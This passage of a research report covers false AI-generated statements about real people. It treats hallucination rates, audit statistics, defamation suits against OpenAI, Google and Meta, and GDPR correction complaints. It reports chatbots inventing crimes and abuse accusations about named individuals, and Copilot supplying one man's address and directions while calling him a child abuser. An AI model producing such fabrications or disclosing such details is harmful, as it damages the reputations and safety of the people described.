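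Deliberately miscalibrating a model can also lower its error rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Miao and Kearns cut false statements by up to 40 percent by making models overconfident about some of the facts in their training data. When Ramesh and colleagues tried this on a very simple model with invented facts, the improvement was modest and uneven.

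Retrieval helps too, if a web page gives the date. But a search for Daniel Smith's birthday may well find another Daniel Smith, and when a search finds nothing, a model still scores better under ordinary grading if it guesses. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the research, concludes that no single method removes false answers and that combinations work best. The floor therefore helps explain why models have tended to fail on obscure people, but it is a poor guide to how a chatbot that searches and declines to answer will perform.

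### Eight kinds of inaccuracy

A birthday is easy to grade because it is either right or wrong. Many damaging statements about people are partly true. Magnussen and Böhme sort the possibilities into eight kinds:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents something | A man with no link to any killing becomes a convicted murderer |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong | A whistleblower in a bribery case becomes an offender |
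| Relation | Two parties are connected, but in another way | Someone who received an award from a group becomes its treasurer |
| Identity | The model confuses or merges people with similar names | An actor gets an athlete's birthplace |
| Time | The information is outdated or has the wrong date | Nicola Sturgeon is still Scotland's first minister in December 2024 |
| Location | The place is wrong | A resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, lives in the United Kingdom |
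| Context | A statement moves to another setting | Bob Marley confesses in an interview to the shooting in his song |
| Inference | The model concludes too much | A woman must be a mother |

Magnussen and Böhme began their taxonomy with five kinds and expanded it to eight after discussions with experts. One statement can belong to several kinds. Because few cases had been documented, they worked partly from known weaknesses of language models, and some of their examples are invented. The taxonomy therefore doesn't show how common each kind is, which they plan to measure in a large test.

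Existing tests have a gap. Questions with short answers work well for dates and places, but a wrong role or context is more likely to appear in a longer answer, where every name and event may be real and only the connection between them is false. A model's score on birthdays therefore does little to predict how often it will misidentify a witness as a suspect.

Magnussen and Böhme blame part of the gap on the priorities of privacy research. None of the several widely cited surveys they checked on privacy in language models mentioned the accuracy of personal data, although European data protection law treats accuracy as a principle in its own right. The surveys concentrate on leaks and attacks that expose true information. The selection was small and informal, but the finding fits the other evidence here. Staufer's 2025 test, for example, measures what a model has retained about people so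 that developers know what to remove.

Protection against leaks can make models less accurate. Ramesh and colleagues studied differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that no single piece of text has much influence on the model. They trained an older open model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles about AI. Without the noise, 38 percent of the claims it then generated on those topics were correct, compared with 32 percent under the stronger of two noise settings. The model wrote false claims in place of what it had failed to learn, rather than leaving those facts out. The experiment did not involve facts about people, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be for them. Still, most private individuals appear in very few documents, and this method makes rare facts the hardest to learn.

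### How much a clean answer proves

Unlike a credit file, which either contains a false late payment or doesn't, a language model has some probability of producing a particular false statement each time somebody asks. Anyone outside the company that provides the model can only estimate that probability from repeated answers.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Smith 300 times and every answer is free of the false claim. If the true share of false answers is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. With 95 percent confidence, then, the rate is no higher than about 1 percent, and up to about 100 of the next 10,000 answers could still be false. Fewer trials prove much less:

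| Clean answers in a row | Highest false-answer rate not ruled out | False answers in the next 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Each of the clean biographies in Monperrus's test belongs in the first row. The same arithmetic makes complaints hard for a provider to check. If the true error rate is 1 percent, an employee who asks the question ten times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no error and may conclude that the person who complained made it up.

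The calculation requires independent trials, but repeated answers at temperature zero are nearly identical. In the Thinking Machines test, all 1,000 answers about Feynman began with the same text, so they count as a single trial for anything in that opening.

The bound also holds only for the kinds of prompt in the sample. Three hundred error-free answers to "Who is Daniel Smith?" do not show how often the model will err on "Has Daniel Smith ever been arrested?", or on the same question in Spanish, with web search switched on, or after the provider has updated the model. Wording can matter a lot. In Staufer's test, Llama 3.1 8B held 38.8 percent of the facts about well-known people under the strict scoring, but above 80 percent when he counted a fact as held if any one of the wordings produced it.

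### An audit to match the FTC's

An audit of chatbots could follow the same steps as the FTC's audit of credit reports, but several of them would be harder.

The FTC could sample from the credit bureaus' files, but AI providers have no list of the people their models might describe, so researchers would need another source, such as a voter roll. They would then ask the models questions that a landlord, an employer or a new acquaintance might ask, some with only a name and some with a town or job added. The extra detail helps distinguish people who share a name, but Staufer and colleagues warn that it can also steer a model toward stereotypes. The researchers should choose the questions themselves rather than leave the choice to the people being described, because participants in the European study worried most about their phone numbers and medical conditions, yet fewer than 3 percent picked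 either one to test.

Asking three chatbots 20 questions about each of 1,000 people, 300 times per question, would produce 18 million answers, too many for people to read. Participants could instead mark each distinct claim once, with help from a trained interviewer, and a model could count the repeats. Monperrus tried five models as graders. The best found 88 percent of the falsehoods on a list he supplied, and 99 percent of the passages it flagged were real matches. It could not be relied on to find falsehoods missing from the list, so people would still have to read a good sample of the answers.

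The weakest point of the FTC's study was that it took a changed entry as proof of an error. Researchers studying language models could avoid this by comparing disputed claims with diplomas, court records and other documents. They would also have to decide in advance which errors are serious enough to count, since they would have no equivalent of a credit score to recalculate.

The researchers would then report errors to the providers and ask the same questions again some weeks later. The FTC could compare each report with a saved copy, but a chatbot may change in the meantime for reasons unrelated to any complaint. To account for such changes, the researchers could report only a random half of the errors and use the other half as a comparison.

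No one appears to have published such an audit. The study by Staufer and colleagues comes closest in its choice of people, but it tested one model on short traits, with hints, and nobody asked the provider to correct anything. Monperrus checked the accuracy of complete answers, but only for one person. Even a full audit would measure only how often answers are false, not how often landlords, employers and others ask chatbots about private individuals. The best evidence on that is probably in the providers' logs.

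## Defamation suits over AI statements

Court papers sometimes show what a company did after someone complained about a false AI statement, which tests of language models don't record. There are few such papers so far. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026), a post on a blog run by law professors, counted nine defamation claims over AI output in US courts. Much of what the plaintiffs say in these cases is still unproven.

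To win a defamation case in the United States, a person generally has to show that a false and damaging statement about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. For a private individual, fault usually means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

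### Brian Hood and Mark Walters

In 2023, Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, said that ChatGPT had described him as convicted and jailed in a bribery scandal. He was actually the whistleblower. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the statement and warned that he might sue. He never did, mainly because of the cost, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of five AI defamation disputes based on court papers and press reports. By February 2024, OpenAI had changed what newer versions of ChatGPT said about him, while an older version returned an error message when users asked about him. His complaint seems to have worked, though the error message suggests that OpenAI only blocked his name in the older version.

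Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued without complaining first. On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news website, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the text and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and pasted only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but when he kept trying, it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money.

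Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had the real document and knew Walters well. He established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) adds that the two men later tried to reproduce the error and that there is no evidence it recurred. This is one party's account, and a failure to reproduce the error proves little unless they tried many times.

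In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives three grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned him repeatedly about errors, and ChatGPT's own replies had told him that it could not read the document.
- Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. He argued that it was careless to release a product known to make mistakes, but the court thought this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it was.
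- Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because Georgia law requires a request for a correction or retraction first, and he had not made one.

Law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to teach much. He points out that Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts against errors industry-leading. A company of OpenAI's size, he adds, more or less sets the industry standard by which courts then judge it. He also notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, such suits are pointless. But the ruling on disclaimers depended heavily on Riehl's circumstances. A landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant has no original document to compare with the answer, and may have no reason to doubt it.

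### Two notices and 22 statements

Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, has sued two AI companies. He sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely placed him in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled that August for an undisclosed amount, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and hallucination in its AI. The settlement did not resolve whether Meta was legally responsible for the statements.

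His suit against Google describes a much longer history of complaints. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that in December 2023 Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, falsely linked him to a white supremacist and cited articles that did not exist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day and asked for details by email. In February 2024 he posted again, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His lawyers sent formal notices on July 31 and August 12, 2025. Google's legal support team confirmed receiving them, but Starbuck says that Google did nothing.

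He is suing over 22 statements, all made after both legal notices, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Google has not argued that any of them is true. They fall into five groups:

| False claim | Statements | Dates | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 9 | August 14 to October 9 | Number and names of the accusers, and whether the setting was film, music or a youth group |
| Part in the Capitol riot | 4 | August 15 to 27 | Where he stood, what he did there and what the evidence was |
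| Abuse or stalking | 4 | August 14 to 19 | Whether the victim was a nanny, an ex-wife (he has none) or someone else |
| Crimes or a criminal record | 4 | August 19 to October 17 | Breach of a restraining order, an assault, a shooting |
| False claim of military service | 1 | August 14 | |

Correcting a single sentence would have stopped few of the false statements about Starbuck. According to the complaint, Google's AI went on to name more than a dozen other women after the first invented accuser, citing new nonexistent articles, so blocking the first name would not have stopped the rest. The riot claim also changed between answers. One placed Starbuck near the Capitol, another mentioned a photograph of him in a doorway, and a third claimed that he livestreamed and later cooperated with the FBI. A filter that searched for the wording of the first answer would have missed the others.

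A chatbot called Gemma produced the statements up to August 21, and Gemini, Bard's successor, produced nearly all the later ones, so a change to one might not have protected Starbuck from the other. To catch all 22 statements, Google would have needed a rule covering whole subjects, such as any claim that Starbuck had committed a crime or been accused of one. A rule that broad would also block true statements if applied to other people.

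Starbuck wants at least $15 million and an order that Google's AI not repeat any statement the court finds defamatory. He acknowledges that Delaware law requires such an order to be narrowly tailored to what the court has decided. If judges treat the substance of a claim as the "statement", the order could cover every version of the riot story, but it still might not cover a new accusation.

The complaint also describes apologies generated by the chatbots. On August 14, Gemma generated one answer calling the abuse accusations a fabrication and others repeating similar accusations. An apology in a chat is more generated text and doesn't affect what the next user sees.

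### How notice can become evidence of fault

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Judge Adams, 2026), Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. The judge refused on July 24. At this stage, a Delaware judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win.

Without a complaint, it is hard to show that anyone at an AI company knew about a particular falsehood. OpenAI argued in the Walters case that none of its employees knew of the answer before Riehl saw it, and its expert said that a provider cannot feasibly check the accuracy of each answer as the model writes it. Once a person has complained, it is harder for the company to claim it did not know. Adams wrote that a plaintiff can prove actual malice with circumstantial evidence, such as a defendant's refusal to acknowledge a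 known error or retract a false statement. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had made a similar point when Starbuck filed his suit, saying that it might be enough to show actual malice if Google's executives and lawyers knew about the statements and the statements continued.

A notice is useful for this purpose only if it covers the statement in question. Neither side gave the court the two legal notices, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they identified. Both came before all 22 statements, so they can't have quoted those answers, though they may have described earlier answers that made the same claims. If Starbuck's lawyers wrote that he was not at the Capitol, Google had been told the riot claim was false before it appeared on August 15. If they never mentioned a shooting, Google knew only that its systems tended to invent crimes for Starbuck, not that they would accuse him of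 a shooting. The law is unsettled on whether knowing about such a tendency amounts to reckless disregard for a new falsehood. This may be the most important question in the case for people in Starbuck's position, because hallucinations vary so much.

Starbuck will also have to prove actual malice by the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, that might be an editor, but nobody approves a chatbot's answers one at a time. Google objected that the notices had gone to its legal department instead of its engineers. Adams would not assume, before any evidence had been presented, that the legal department had no role in policing the chatbot's answers.

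Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this in a complaint. The issue is likely to come up again, because a company's failure to do something impossible is weak evidence that it was reckless. Google could presumably have made its chatbots decline questions about Starbuck, though this would have made them less useful to people who wanted accurate answers about him.

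### Why Walters lost and Starbuck did not

The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the judges were answering different questions:

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Judgment after the exchange of evidence | Request to dismiss before it |
| Who saw the statement | One man, who knew it was false | Allegedly his children, colleagues, strangers and up to 2.8 million users |
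| Disclaimers | OpenAI proved that Riehl had seen them | Not in the complaint, so the judge did not rely on them |
| Notice before the suit | None | Allegedly posts, emails and two legal notices |
| Harm | Walters admitted there was none | Alleged emotional distress |

Starbuck's evidence that other people saw the statements is weaker than the table suggests. The figure of 2.8 million users comes from an answer in which Gemini gave the number 2,843,917. Adams accepted it for now because it was "at least possible" that the system tracked such figures and had reported them correctly. The Volokh Conspiracy's post expressed doubt that a chatbot's factual statements are evidence at all. That doubt seems right, since a language model can make up a precise number, and nothing in the complaint indicates that Gemini had access to usage records.

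Two strangers asked Starbuck about claims they attributed to Google's AI, one about assault accusations and the other about the riot. He has not named them, and his lawyer conceded that finding them could be a problem. He will need to show that real people read the claims, much as the plaintiffs in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* needed to show that their reports had gone to an outside company.

Google may also be able to prove that its warnings reached the people who saw the statements, and it is likely to question how Starbuck and others obtained the answers. Its spokesman, quoted in Hot Air's *David vs Goliath* (2025), said, "If you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading." If the evidence supports Google on these points, Starbuck could still lose for reasons similar to those in Walters's case.

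### False summaries above the search results

People searching Google may read AI output without choosing to use a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary links and cite web pages as sources.

Jimmy Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and won early release from a ten-year sentence by helping the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, a story told in the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. They cited his Wikipedia page, which did not contain these claims. The system may have confused him with Hall, though no court has examined the cause. Keene says he complained three times in about a month, and that Google apologized each time and blamed an AI error.

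On September 14, 2026, federal judge Thomas Durkin in Illinois let most of the case proceed. Google had argued that its disclaimer tells users the summaries may include mistakes, but Keene's lawyer had run test searches and seen no disclaimer. Durkin left that dispute for later. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes much of his reasoning. He thought someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts, unlike a journalist who knowingly asks a chatbot to write a summary. Linking to an accurate page did not protect Google either, because a citation makes it seem safe to rely on the summary without opening the page.

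Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports on the new complaint Keene filed on October 14. He now alleges that an Overview on June 15, 2026 repeated, word for word, a 2025 statement that he was serving a life sentence in a North Carolina prison. If the date is right, the falsehood came back about a year after he complained. Other Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and said in late September that he had gone to prison for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene did receive a ten-year sentence for a drug offense, but he says he never faced a weapons charge. The July and September statements are closer to the truth than the murder claims, which makes them harder to recognize as false. Google had not yet responded to the new complaint in the record Bot Mutiny reviewed.

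Other cases have produced less information about complaints. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview had allegedly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the company says none of the sources Google cited reported such a lawsuit. In a letter served with the suit, the company claimed $24.7 million in losses for 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court. No ruling on the statement itself was known by mid-November.

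Sergii Grybniak's suits against Google and X concern a smaller distortion. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale, but he settled the fraud allegations without admitting them. He alleges that AI summaries stated that a federal court had found him responsible for deception or fraud, and continued to do so after he had told both companies. An employee checking this complaint would find a real accusation, court ruling and $100,000 penalty, and would have to read the documents closely to see that the ruling concerned registration rather than fraud.

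### The Munich injunction

In 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two local publishers. Anyone who searched for the publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" got an AI summary that linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps. One source cited in the summaries was a law firm's warning about a different company. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier that year, but Google had not corrected the summaries, according to press reports collected by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

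Under European rules, a search engine that passively lists other people's content is generally not liable for it until it learns of an obvious violation and fails to act. Google relied on that protection, but the court held that an AI summary is new content that Google itself creates by evaluating pages and restating them in its own words (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). On that reasoning, the publishers would have had a claim even without sending the letter, whereas Starbuck needs his notices to show what Google knew. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

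American courts have yet to settle the similar question of whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for content their users create, also covers generative AI. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) wrote that nobody had yet determined this. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that it does not. None of the three grounds in Walters's case involved this immunity, and Google did not rely on it in asking Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit. The argument against immunity seems strongest for statements like those about Starbuck, where no user or website supplied the accusation. It is less clear for a summary that faithfully repeats someone else's false article.

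### Who ends up in court

Most of these plaintiffs are well known or run a business. They can pay lawyers or attract them, and their public reputation makes harm easier to show. A private individual would usually have to prove only negligence, but would still need to show that someone read the statement and that it caused harm, and would need enough money to sue. Even Hood, a mayor, gave up because of the cost. Private individuals may also never learn about the statement, for example when a landlord asks a chatbot about a tenant.

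As with credit disputes, looking only at lawsuits misses the complaints that led to a correction. In 2025, a Google summary accused a Sydney newspaper illustrator of a child's murder because the illustrator's name appeared beside a story about the case. UTS reports that Google quickly corrected it. This case shows that private individuals can get corrections, but a handful of such stories can't establish how often they do.

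None of the five disputes in the Taiwanese survey had led to an award of damages by November 15, 2026. Walters's case is the only one in which a court has ruled on the evidence, and he had not told OpenAI about the error before he sued. The cases in which people say the falsehoods continued after they complained have so far produced only allegations, a settlement and preliminary rulings. If Starbuck's suit goes ahead, Google may have to disclose who read his notices, what fixes they tried and whether it could have stopped the statements.

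## Requests for correction under data protection law

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, dropped the idea of suing OpenAI because of the cost. Requesting a correction is free under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. People can ask almost any organization that handles data about them to correct mistakes in that data, and they don't have to show that a mistake harmed them or that anyone else saw it.

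### The right to rectification

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. This duty applies even if nobody complains. Article 16 adds the right to rectification, which lets people have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain cases, such as when the organization had no legal ground for holding the data.

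According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, an organization must respond to a request within one month. It can take up to two months more if the request is complex or the organization has received many, provided it tells the person. After correcting or erasing data, the organization must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, under Article 19 of the GDPR, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A credit bureau has to do this only if the person asks, and usually only for reports from the past six months.

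Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who contests the accuracy of their personal data can have its use restricted while the organization checks it. A credit bureau, by contrast, can keep reporting a disputed entry while it reinvestigates. But the bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify, and the GDPR has no equally explicit rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered accuracy and evidence in *Deldits*, a case about an asylum register. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian known as VP obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 with medical certificates stating that VP was born female but had a male gender identity. Hungary nevertheless registered VP as female, and in 2022 refused to change the entry because VP had not proved that surgery had taken place.

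The court held that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which they were collected. If Hungary recorded gender to identify people, the accurate entry would appear to be the gender VP lived in. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence of a mistake, but it could not require surgery.

This test is hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody collects an invented accusation for any purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot who Daniel Smith is wants to be informed, and a false answer defeats that purpose. A provider could argue that its model exists to write plausible text, so a false answer is no more inaccurate than a line in a novel, but that seems right only if the user asked for a novel.

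### What happened to three complaints

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a false date instead of responding that the information was unavailable. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but this would also have blocked all other information about him. OpenAI did not disclose what data it held on him or where they came from.

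The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, and OpenAI sent Schrems more information in June 2024, which noyb considered incomplete. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, in Dublin. When a company operates across borders, the GDPR generally puts that country's authority in charge. Ireland's Data Protection Commission assigned the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. Nineteen months after the filing, noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still showed the complaint as pending, with that assignment as the latest entry.

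Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb (2025), which filed a complaint for him, says that no one has accused him of a crime. But the story included his real home town, the correct number and sex of his children, and roughly the right age gap between them. When Holmen wrote to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

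In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a fine, a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and notice of that restriction to everyone who had received the output.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the incorrect data may still be in the model. That would be a good objection if the model had learned the accusation from its training data. But it may have put the story together from patterns in texts about other people, in which case OpenAI would need to correct a tendency rather than delete a false entry. The tendency could still matter, because ChatGPT doesn't search the web for every question.

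noyb tried to keep this case out of Ireland. It filed against OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office, where a LinkedIn search had found 22 employees, mostly in sales and customer service, had no real say over the model. The attempt failed, and by June 2025 the Irish commission had taken the lead. The log kept by noyb still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, with no new entry for over a year.

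Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on trials in Tübingen for decades, got a faster response from a regulator but no lasting correction. Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These were descriptions of defendants in cases he had covered. The heise online article *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot also supplied his address and phone number and, on request, directions to his home. The authorities rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had written the statements.

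An official from the Bavarian data protection authority then contacted Microsoft, and the accusations disappeared, but they returned a few days later. The GDPR has no equivalent of a credit bureau's duty to notify people when it reinserts deleted information, so Bernklau had to keep checking himself. Copilot later seems to have stopped discussing him at all. The authority does not appear to have published a decision.

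Correcting the source material could not have fixed this error, because the material was accurate. According to The Decoder, Bernklau suspects that his own court reports led the system to describe him as the perpetrator. Removing those reports from the training data might have weakened the association, but would also have removed accurate journalism. Blocking his name protects him from the accusations but also makes his work harder to find.

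### A search by email address

One complaint against OpenAI did end, and it provides rare evidence of what the company can look up. In June 2023, a person in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used for training. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes the outcome.

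OpenAI explained that its training data do not link information to identities and have no index like a search engine's. It could search them for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It searched for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The commission asked whether the person was satisfied, received no reply, and recorded the complaint as withdrawn in May 2025, almost 23 months after the original request.

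The search for an email address proves very little, because newspapers rarely print people's email addresses. A model could have trained on a hundred articles about Daniel Smith that never give his. A search for his name would find those articles, but also articles about every other Daniel Smith, and an employee would have to sort them. The promise to filter later training data also doesn't correct false statements the current model generates.

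This was a request to see data, though, not to correct a particular statement. Someone who complains about a false answer can at least supply the question and the answer.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, people can ask for corrections to the model itself. If not, their rights cover only the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models do not store personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns numbers that represent how tokens relate to one another. The same tokens also occur in unrelated words. The EU court has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of these points to a particular person.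 In the authority's view, neither a token like "ller" nor its numerical relationship to "Mü" does.

Researchers have made models reproduce personal data from their training text, which looks like strong evidence against this position. Hamburg replies that a model can produce a matching text by coincidence, and that checking for this requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Under the court's case law, data are personal only if someone could identify the person lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Hamburg also doubts that extraction attacks meet this standard, because they require expertise and money and may be illegal in Germany.

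Storing names as fragments doesn't show that a model contains no names, since a text file also stores a name as codes that occur in thousands of other words. A better argument is that a model writes something new each time, while a file returns what somebody put into it. But the new text often contains facts from the training data, even without an attack to extract them. The small models in Staufer's 2025 test reliably linked some people to their true birthplaces, which is hard to explain if training keeps only general patterns. Hamburg's description fits obscure people better, since the same models held far fewer facts about them.

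Denmark's authority had taken a position like Hamburg's in 2023, but other German regulators lean toward the opposite view. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the Baden-Württemberg authority noted in October 2024 that numbers that encode data may make a person identifiable. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), wrote that language models can reproduce verbatim personal information from their training data.

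In September 2024, the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, whether a trained model is always free of personal data. The EDPB (2024) answered that authorities have to examine each model. According to Mondaq's summary of the test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining them through ordinary queries are both insignificant. CNIL applied this test in its January 2026 guidance and concluded that language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

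| Authority | Are there personal data in the weights? | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI | No | Access to, and correction or erasure of, the chatbot's input and output |
| EDPB | It depends on the model | The same, plus rights over the model unless it is anonymous |
| CNIL | Generally yes, for language models trained on public sources | A check of what the model holds, then retraining if that is proportionate, or otherwise a filter |

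The dispute matters less when a statement is invented. Holmen could demand a correction even in Hamburg, because the false answer named him and the data protection authority there accepts that the GDPR covers a model's output. A search of the weights for memorized data might find nothing about him, since his supposed crimes may not have been in the training text. The dispute matters more to someone like Schrems, whose real birth date is a public fact that a model could have memorized, and to anyone who wants a true but private detail removed.

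Whether a model's weights contain personal data also affects who has to act. If they don't, a company that runs another developer's model on its own server has duties only over its chatbot's input and output. Hamburg's data protection authority also says that unlawful training by the developer does not make the company's use of the model unlawful.

### What the French authority expects of a provider

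CNIL accepts that a provider often cannot identify a person in its model, because methods for tracing how a particular text affected the weights are still at the research stage. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organization that can show it cannot identify someone doesn't have to gather more data just to do so, but it must still let the person provide information that would help identify them.

The guidance suggests that the provider ask the person for the prompts that they think reveal the data. If the provider still has the training text, it can search for the person there and test whether the model reproduces what it finds. CNIL recommends a set procedure for these tests, with a list of carefully chosen prompts. If the tests are inconclusive, the provider should tell the person that the model may still have memorized something. It should also check whether the statement came from the model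 or from documents that the system retrieved, because a different company may be responsible for the documents.

CNIL regards retraining on corrected data as the most effective remedy, but a provider may refuse if the cost is out of proportion to the harm. In one example, a public figure asks to be removed from a language model that accurately describes what public figures do. The provider can in principle refuse because retraining is expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a person received for a claim, and the provider must propose a solution. CNIL counts false accusations of crime among the harms that weigh in a person's favor. Under this approach, Schrems probably could not require a provider to retrain its model to correct his birthday, while Holmen would have a strong claim to some effective remedy.

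That remedy would most likely be an output filter. Retraining works by correcting the training data first, and the training data about Holmen may have contained no errors. Providers can also hold requests until the next scheduled training run and use filters in the meantime. CNIL prefers general rules that keep personal data out of answers, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained, partly because a blacklist could reveal who is on it. General rules suit a customer service bot better than a chatbot that people use to look up the mayor, so the chatbot's provider may end up using a blacklist.

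*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research and official guidance, describes a "dangerous loophole" if providers can claim that they cannot identify anyone. The risk is real for someone who wants to know what a model has memorized, but smaller for someone who can show the provider a false answer containing their full name. The survey also cites legal scholars who reject CNIL's view of costs. They argue that people are entitled to full retraining under Article 17 because it is the only method with a proven guarantee of erasure. However, if one person's request could force a company to rebuild a large model, no such model could stay in service for long. CNIL's balancing is the more workable reading, although the company that would have to pay makes the first estimate of the cost.

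On the duty to inform recipients, CNIL wants providers to supply updated models to their users and to encourage holders of old versions to delete them. It does not discuss notifying people who read a false answer in a chat, which noyb requested for Holmen.

### The Italian fine and its annulment

No European data protection authority appears to have ordered a provider to correct a false AI statement about a person. Italy's authority, the Garante, went furthest against OpenAI. In March 2023 it temporarily barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy, citing ChatGPT's inaccuracy among other concerns. It lifted the ban in April on condition that OpenAI take several measures. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the first under the GDPR for generative AI.

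The Garante fined OpenAI on the grounds that the company had failed to report a data breach, trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, informed people poorly, and failed to check users' ages or carry out a publicity campaign that the authority had ordered. The grounds did not include inaccuracy.

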